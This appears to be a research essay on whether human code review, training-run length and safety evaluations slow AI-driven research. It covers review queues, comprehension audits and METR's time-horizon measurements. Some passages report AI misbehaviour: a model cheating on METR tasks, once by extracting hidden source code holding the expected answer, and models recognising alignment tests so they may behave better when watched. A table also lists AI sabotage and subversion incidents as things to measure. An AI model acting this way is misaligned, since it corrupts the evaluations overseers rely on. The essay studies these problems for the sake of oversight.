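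Finally, there is a limit to how many AI researchers a developer can use at once. Two copies of the same discovery are worth no more than one, so Trammell argues that extra agents help only if the developer can divide the work, avoid duplication and combine the results. In his model, useful research effort is limited by either the supply of researchers or the ability to coordinate them, whichever is scarcer. This gives three possibilities:

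- If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, progress accelerates as in standard models of an intelligence explosion.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

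AI agents have some advantages over people because they can share code and experiment logs instantly and a new copy needs no training period. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but nobody has measured it. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### If the training run never gets shorter

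A fixed training time greatly weakens the argument about human checks. In the earlier example of 90 days of machine work and 10 days of checks, suppose that 60 of the 90 days are a training run that never gets shorter, while the other 30 days halve each generation.

| Generation | Training (days) | Other machine work (days) | Checks (days) | Cycle time (days) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
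| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 85 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 60 | 7.5 | 10 | 77.5 | 12.9% |
| 3 | 60 | 3.8 | 10 | 73.8 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 60 | 0.9 | 10 | 70.9 | 14.1% |
| Limit | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 14.3% |

The human share rises only from 10% to a limit of about 14%, compared with 78% by generation 5 when all the machine work speeds up. Once the other work takes almost no time, a careful developer still falls behind, but slowly, completing six generations in 420 days while one that skips the checks completes seven.

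The longer the run, the smaller the maximum share of the cycle that checks can take. Ten days of checks would never exceed about 9% of a cycle with a 100-day run, but would approach half of a cycle with a ten-day run.

AI may well help shorten training runs. Anthropic regularly tests how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the result rose from about 3 times the original speed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. But experts have already worked far more on full training runs than on a test problem, so there is less left to gain. Developers can also use any speedup to train a larger model instead of finishing earlier, as Gustafson's colleagues did when they ran larger simulations.

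A developer can also skip pretraining for a generation by improving an existing pretrained model with reinforcement learning, then using the result for research. If the reinforcement learning took 15 days and the other machine work took almost no time, the ten days of checks would make up nearly 40% of the cycle.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training of this kind to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the long pretraining run limits how quickly a developer can replace its base model, but shorter generations continue in between, and checks would matter most in those.

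### Lambert's case against a runaway loop

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is making AI research much faster but doubts that the gains will compound. He predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, but over the longer run he expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute brings more waste and repetition.

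Part of Lambert's argument is that the work AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can keep lowering a single number, such as a model's loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers get many ideas to work together without making the model worse at something else. Lambert says more than 90% of the challenge of training after pretraining is getting the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would design models automatically, but says it never changed his job.

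He also doubts that a developer can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher who directs three or four benefits a lot, and some people can handle 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He argues that AI systems that take over assigning tasks will soon face the same problem. The agents are also similar, so they tend to propose similar solutions. The intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments ultimately limit the pace.

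METR's estimate resolves only part of this. Lambert expected rapid gains in 2026, so one doubling of the pace is consistent with his view, but a second or third would be much harder to reconcile with it. Still, the gains at Anthropic surprised some people who study the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

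Cotra's calculation is a stronger reply to Lambert's point about agents. If Anthropic's researchers get ten times as much done, the company has probably gained more than it could have by hiring any number of people, which suggests that extra AI labor is still useful. That inference depends on her assumptions and on METR's 80% guess. Trammell agrees with Lambert that today's agents are too alike, and calls this a severe limitation, but he expects developers to make them more varied over time because they can change a model far more easily than a person's way of thinking.

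Experts still disagree about how far the acceleration will go. In a November 2026 discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Several of the limits Lambert describes are human: the researcher who has to supervise the agents, the few experts whose judgment the work depends on, and the leaders who decide which projects get compute. If he is right, the loop won't accelerate out of control, but human attention will still slow it, so a developer would have a reason to cut human review even if its training runs never got shorter.

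## Human code review and sign-off under a rising volume of work

Human review can slow a research loop through the time each check takes, which the earlier examples held at ten days per cycle, and through the wait before a check begins. The first depends on how fast people read and decide. The wait also depends on how much work arrives, so it can grow even if reviewers don't slow down.

### How the queue grows

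The simplest model in queueing theory treats a review team as a single desk. Changes arrive at random moments, some need more time than others, and the desk handles them in order. The average time from submission to approval is then 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in changes per day. For a team that can review 100 changes a day:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to approval |
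|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days |
| 90 | 0.1 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| Above 100 | Grows without end |

The review itself takes 0.01 days on average in every row. With 50 arrivals a day, half of the time to approval is waiting, and with 99 nearly all of it is. Going from 90 arrivals to 99 adds 10% more work but makes the average time to approval ten times as long, so a team can seem to be keeping up until shortly before it falls behind. For the team with 99 arrivals, raising capacity by just 1%, from 100 reviews a day to 101, would halve the average time to approval.

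When changes arrive faster than a team can review them, the backlog grows every day. A team that can review 100 changes a day but receives 120 will be 600 changes, or six days of work, behind after a month. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes this situation in *The Final Bottleneck*, citing the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. He writes that many changes in projects like this become impossible to merge because the rest of the code has changed in the meantime.

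A queue can therefore make human checks take longer with each generation, especially at a developer that fits more and more research into cycles of constant length. But the queue doesn't have to delay the next model if reviewers check the changes on the critical path first.

### Signs that reviewers are falling behind

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. The line count may be more relevant for reviewers, because a line takes time to read even if it adds little value.

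The bottleneck that Anthropic reports in human code review has a parallel outside engineering. Employees working with AI came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue, so someone has to decide which deserve time and computing power.

Meta has similar problems, according to figures cited in *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026). Over a year, the lines in a typical change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, so each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes pending. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. At the same reading speed, that would rise to 21% with three times as much code to review, and to 56% with eight times as much.

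*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026), from Google's Office of the CTO, also reports that the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and Anthropic also sells a review tool, so both have an interest in describing the problem as serious. The Meta figures are harder to dismiss because they come from Meta's own records of changes and reviews.

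### Four responses and their costs

A team can limit how many changes reach its reviewers. Ronacher cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. This suits projects that receive a lot of poor work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found in a survey of reviewers that 61% considered low-effort, AI-generated changes from newcomers a problem, including 26% who called them a major one. An AI developer loses more by turning changes away, because its own agents produce changes it wants. Its research then moves only as fast as its reviewers can work, while its competitors' research doesn't have that limit, which is why some people want the whole industry to slow down together.

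Hiring more reviewers keeps the depth of review the same, but the team has to grow as fast as the code. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) point out that review capacity grows only in proportion to headcount. If output doubled every generation, a team of 100 reviewers would have to grow to 3,200 after five generations. Engineers who no longer write code can review instead, but a company can reassign them only once.

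Reviewing a sample saves the most time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that if a person must read every line, agents can't produce more than people can read. It proposes matching the depth of review to the risk. A dangerous change might need automated analysis, tests written by both people and machines, a security check, approval from the team that owns the code, and a limited trial before full use. But someone must judge the risk before reading the code closely, and a fault in a change that looked harmless will get through. Choosing changes at random avoids that judgment and gives a fair estimate of how common faults are, but a team that reads a tenth of its changes this way leaves about 90% of the faulty ones unread.

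Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Teams often use review to share knowledge and agree on a design as well as to catch faults. If a team agreed on the design before an agent wrote the code, reviewers would have less to settle afterward, though they would still need to look for faults.

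### Shallow review

The remaining response is to review less thoroughly, which is the easiest to adopt because nobody has to announce it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models why this happens. A reviewer skims an AI draft, estimates the risk, and checks it fully only if the risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when a missed error would do more harm or when a full check catches more errors. It rises when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others.

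Suppose a review takes half an hour and catches half of all errors, and a missed error takes 50 hours to repair. A review then saves an average of 25 hours times the chance of an error, so it is worth doing if that chance is above 2%. If a long queue means each review also delays other work by an hour and a half, the threshold rises to 8%. A sensible reviewer will then approve changes with a 2% to 8% chance of error without checking them, though the same person would have checked them a month earlier, when the queue was shorter.

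*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its engineers to double their output. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. The remaining human reviews also became less thorough, although AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments after the order.

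*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people over 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Meanwhile, the time until a review was complete became 3.5 times as long. Changes probably waited longer in the queue and then got less attention when reviewed.

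Better code could also explain the rise in approvals, but approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and the same projects approved a falling share of human-written changes over the same period. The changes also didn't get smaller. Reviewers may still have learned which kinds of agent code they could trust, so some of the lost scrutiny may have been unnecessary. A study of Claude Code users points in that direction. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual.

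Skimming was common at Anthropic too. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of the company's proposed changes used to get substantive review comments, compared with 54% after it introduced an automated reviewer. If most of the new comments are useful, people had been missing something worth mentioning in more than a third of all changes. A person still decides whether to approve a change, so the tool adds comments to consider without removing the wait for a decision. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers at another company who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it.

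### Approving without understanding

An approval makes a system safer only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad change. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault. A reviewer who understands the code and catches 80% of the faults leaves about 2% of approved changes faulty. A reviewer who skims and catches 10% leaves about 9% faulty, hardly better than the 10% with no review. The company records a human approval in both cases.

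AI-written code is easy to approve after a quick skim. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* say it looks clean and conventional even when it is wrong. They also say the reasons for a design are often missing, because no human author ever had them in mind. In Kerner's survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

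Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one agent action after another stop paying close attention. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming code is correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they usually work.

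*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing that he barely looks at raw code anymore. He thought human researchers were losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of research done by models.

The same problem affects sign-off on experiments. A person who approves a result needs enough information to check it, such as the random seeds or a log of what the system did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code but only 38% with the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. An AI company can keep such records for its own reviewers, but someone still has to find time to read them.

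### How reviewers can lose their skill

Mitchell and colleagues recount an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. For code review, this would mean people get worse at checking code as they stop writing it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this idea in a randomized trial with 52 programmers. All had more than a year of experience with Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and explaining the concepts they had just used.

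Participants who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more.

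How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four participants who handed over all the coding were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86%. These groups are too small to show that the way people used the assistant caused the difference in scores.

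The trial shows that AI can prevent people from learning something new. It doesn't show that experienced reviewers forget what they already know, and the quiz came right after the task, so the long-term effect is uncertain. The result is still worrying for AI research, because reviewers must keep learning a codebase that agents constantly change. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be stronger with coding agents, which need less input than a chat assistant. If reviewers understand less of the code, each careful review takes longer. The team can then complete fewer reviews while more work arrives, so the queue grows faster.

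### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Under this definition, approving work without understanding it is not oversight. They also distinguish a company's capacity for oversight (its expertise, staff and tools) from the oversight it achieves. A company may have enough good reviewers and still decide not to use them because of the cost or the delay.

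The need for oversight can rise for reasons other than the volume of work. AI systems may make more mistakes than people do, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. For example, approving the next training run matters more if the resulting model will be a bigger jump in ability. The need could fall if AI systems start making fewer mistakes than people.

Meanwhile, the capacity for oversight can shrink. Results may become harder to understand, for example if they rely on new mathematics. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. Time pressure can make them careless. If only a handful of people are left, they may make decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks from anyone else.

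Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of automation and its effects. Six have the most to do with human review:

| Measurement | What it would show | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys after high-stakes decisions | How much AI shaped the choice to start a training run or deploy a model | Lower |
| Researchers' time by activity | How much time goes to checking AI output | Lower |
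| Lists of AI permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval | Lower |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to sabotage real work or hide misbehavior | Moderate |
| Sabotage tests | What share of deliberate sabotage attempts the company's checks catch | Considerable |
| Defect retrospectives | How many faults AI output contains at each level of review, and how long they take to surface | Highest |

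Defect retrospectives would best show whether shallow review does harm. If skimmed changes had no more faults than carefully read ones, a developer could read less without much risk. But the comparison could mislead if reviewers read the riskiest changes most carefully, since those may have more faults to begin with. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which changes get a deeper review.

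Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't tell from such measurements when to stop. For example, it might find that researchers' review time has fallen by a third but not know whether that is too much. They propose testing directly whether people understand the work, with consequences set in advance.

### What public code shows about review

Bodkin and colleagues first looked for signs of less thorough review in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. In early 2024, people wrote about four comments per 1,000 lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.44 (36% of the earlier rate) on changes with traceable AI use and 1.82 (46%) on other changes. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some of the other changes probably contained AI-written code.

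The share of changes that got any human review was steadier, staying near 80% for changes without traceable AI use. It was typically about eight points lower for AI changes, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of active contributors. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes with automation tools, the share fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. The drop was much smaller in projects that were active throughout the study.

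The fall in comments per line exaggerates the decline in human review. Most of it comes from larger changes rather than fewer comments on each one. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change drew about 1.4 human comments in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, while the average length of reviewed changes grew from about 370 lines to 600, or 770 for those with traceable AI use. The line counts also include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read closely, and automated reviewers may now make some of the routine comments. Even so, people are probably giving each line less attention than before.

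### How a comprehension audit works

In a comprehension audit, outside experts question the people on a team about their work to find out whether they understand it. The auditors work inside the company for months, with access to its code, documents and plans. They ask about specific contributions, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes by AI agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments dwindle.

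The auditors study the contribution before telling the team about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defense. The team must explain what the work does, why it has this design and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one team member must give an adequate answer, based on what the team knew when it did the work.

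Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software tries out many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says the software ignores runs that stop early. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though a person reviewed every change to the software.

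In another fictional case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can explain what happened but can't justify leaving out the first run. The engineer's team still passes the audit, because it tests only whether people understand their work. A company would need other checks to catch bad research.

### What a failed audit triggers

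If a team fails, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on it. The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. An executive is responsible for meeting the deadline. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

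A team with smaller gaps gets a conditional pass and a deadline for closing them. It can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting is late, the same restrictions apply until it happens, so a team gains nothing by delaying it.

Most audits wouldn't delay the next model, since work continues unless a team fails its audit. They also avoid the growing queue, because the number of audits needed doesn't depend on how much work the company produces. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%.

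Audits are suitable for detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but not for finding a single dangerous change. If the number of audits stays fixed as output grows, each contribution is less likely to be audited.

### Objections to the audits

Nobody fully understands why large neural networks behave as they do, so Bodkin and colleagues exempt the inner workings of models from their test. Researchers have to understand their software, methods and results, but they don't need to explain a model's behavior better than the rest of the field can.

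Teams might also cram for the meeting or read out answers written by AI. Short notice and follow-up questions make both harder, and auditors can fail a team they suspect of cheating. People have less reason to cheat if a bad result doesn't hurt their careers, so the proposal bans retaliation and assigns responsibility to the team as a whole. These rules also address the worry that companies would use the audits to blame individuals for systems they can't control.

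Auditors may be too lenient or superficial, especially if they depend on the company for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues want qualified auditors with deep access, a board to oversee them, and ideally a rule that the company can't choose its own auditor. Few organizations have the expertise today, and most rely on the voluntary cooperation of a few AI companies.

Some researchers would rather let AI systems do the reviewing and give up on human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review is good enough to replace human review. They would keep requiring human review until a developer can make a strong case that its system is safe without it.

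Competition is the hardest objection to answer. A company that pauses a release after a failed audit loses time to rivals that don't check whether their staff understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, and that companies have their own reasons to avoid losing track of what they build. But neither promise includes testing what the staff understand, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that binding rules for all competitors would be the strongest protection.

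No frontier developer has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits without binding consequences, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company. The estimate excludes the time staff would need to understand their work well enough to pass. If agents produce new contributions faster than people can learn how they work, a team can pass only by producing less.

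## How long safety evaluations take

Safety evaluation can slow down even when there is only one new model to test, because stronger models are harder to measure, whereas code review slows down when more changes arrive than people can read. The earlier example treated Model 2's 15-day wait for evaluation as a single block, but an evaluation involves several kinds of work, and extra computing power speeds up only some of them.

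| Part | What sets the pace | Does more compute help? | Can it start before the model is ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | Experts who write and debug them | Only if AI helps write them | Yes |
| Timing people on the tasks | How fast people work | No | Yes |
| Running the model | Number and length of runs | Yes, up to a point | On earlier versions |
| Reading transcripts | How fast reviewers read | Only if AI does some of the reading | On earlier versions |
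| Trials with human subjects | How fast people learn and experiments run | No | Only the preparation |
| Outside review | Access, interviews, approval of the text | Very little | Partly |
| Decision | How fast leaders weigh the evidence | No | No |

### One round of testing

In METR's standard test of software skills, little of the time goes to running the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. They try it on a small practice set, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they start six runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all.

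In theory, the evaluation runs take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff have to restart some runs. Afterward, they check whether the model ran out of tokens and whether it cheated. AI systems and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, so making the runs instantaneous would save only about a day.

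Compute helps more with heavily automated tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioral audit that tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, which a developer can run in parallel. But automatic scoring can mislead. A March entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Maintainer review measures the usefulness of code better than a test suite does, but it takes longer.

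### Longer tasks take longer to time

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and AI agents usually finish the same task several times faster. To measure this for most tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

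This gets expensive as models improve. Suppose an evaluator wants 30 new tasks and three successful attempts at each:

| Length of each task | Total working time | Shortest time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 720 hours | 1 working day |
| 40 hours | 3,600 hours | 1 working week |
| 160 hours | 14,400 hours | 4 working weeks |

Failed attempts would add to these totals. Hiring more people lets more attempts run at once, but it doesn't shorten any single attempt. An evaluator also can't split a long task among several people, because METR wants tasks that don't break up easily into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, however long the whole set takes.

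None of this has to delay a release if the tasks are ready before the model is, but the evaluator then has to guess how strong future models will be. If a new set of tasks takes six months to build and models' time horizon doubles every six months, the tasks must be twice as long as today's models require. If the time horizon doubles every three months, they must be four times as long, and longer tasks take more time to build and to time. If the evaluator guesses too low, the finished test will be too easy for the newest models.

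### How far measurement reaches now

METR has had trouble making its tasks hard enough to measure new models. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that most of the tasks used for its original measurements had taken people eight hours or less, and that models had nearly saturated even the expanded set. On May 8, it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

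Such a limit arises because METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. If *b* is 1 and the longest tasks take a person eight hours, a model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of those tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon on 89%. With ten such tasks, the evaluator would have to tell the two models apart by about one extra success.

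Under these conditions, a few doubtful runs can change the result completely. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task didn't allow. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

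| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, mainly because of other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those are reasonable grounds, but the trend is least useful for spotting models that break from it, and safety evaluations matter most for those models.

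A test for a 270-hour horizon would need tasks of about that length. One person working 40 hours a week would take almost seven weeks to attempt one task.

METR warned against reading too much into its figures before these problems became acute. In a January post for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author on the time-horizon work, wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. By November 20, METR's latest update was titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

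Tests of a model's behavior take more work to build as models get better at recognizing them. In a study METR published on November 16, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests, which look for bad behavior, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that a setting looked fake or that a task was bait. A model that recognizes an alignment test may behave better than it would in real use, so the tests need to be more realistic. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents.

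### A trial slower than a model generation

Computer tests can't directly show whether a model helps an untrained person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 novices, who attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

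Only 5.2% of participants with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

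The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The organizers gave participants access to two models that came out during the trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, 237 days after the first session. Two days later, METR posted time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

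Setting up the trial took even longer. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in his METR post *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026) that four people had spent over a year on the project. They had to pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. A second trial could reuse much of that work, and Righetti thinks future trials can go faster without losing rigor. He considers the $1.9 million cost less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial well.

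The weeks in the laboratory are harder to cut. Participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer, and extra compute doesn't make cells divide faster. They also needed time to learn from failed attempts. A shorter trial would probably have shown less, because even eight weeks produced too few successes for a precise estimate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it on the core tasks. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

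The result was still useful. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so the trial corrected an overestimate of how much these models could help novices. It also showed how novices perform without AI, which makes later trials easier to interpret. But the result doesn't show that a newer model is safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

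Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks on each model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks predict anything in the real world. Adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. A developer can't do that after publishing a model's weights.

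Righetti's plan would take the trial off the critical path, but in the earlier example of a loop that settles at ten days per generation, about 18 generations would pass between trials. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since safeguards can take months to build. Building them early helps with any slow check, because the developer is less exposed while waiting for the result.

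### How late outside reviews arrive

An outside reviewer usually starts from a developer's own assessment, which describes the models as they were at an earlier date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models as of July 15. SiliconANGLE reported the release of the 186-page document on August 14, 30 days later. METR's review of the section on automated research, published on November 5, found that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. That was 83 days after SiliconANGLE's report and 113 days after the date the assessment described.

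METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 also took weeks or months:

| Document | Date of document | Review published | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11 | March 12 | 29 days |
| Risk report, section on automated research | February | May | Over two months |
| Risk report, section on misalignment | August 14 | October 20 | 67 days |
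| Risk report, section on automated research | August 14 | November 5 | 83 days |

The amount of investigation explains only part of the difference. The last review was part of METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which included interviews and confidential data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight, but it still appeared 67 days after the public report. The fastest review, by METR (2026), covered a report on a single model. Companies also check the reviews for confidential information before publication, which adds another step that runs at human speed.

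The threshold in the August report concerns the pace of research. As Cotra explains, Anthropic's policy treats it as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause. If the pace had doubled by July 15, the following 113 days brought as much progress as 226 days at the old rate.

The review didn't delay Anthropic's research, because the company wasn't waiting for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. In early November, the company said in a stock offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had.

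Anthropic needed METR's warning less than the public did, so the delay mainly affected people outside the company who might have wanted to respond. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report had already called it plausible that AI was more than doubling the speed of research, though Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

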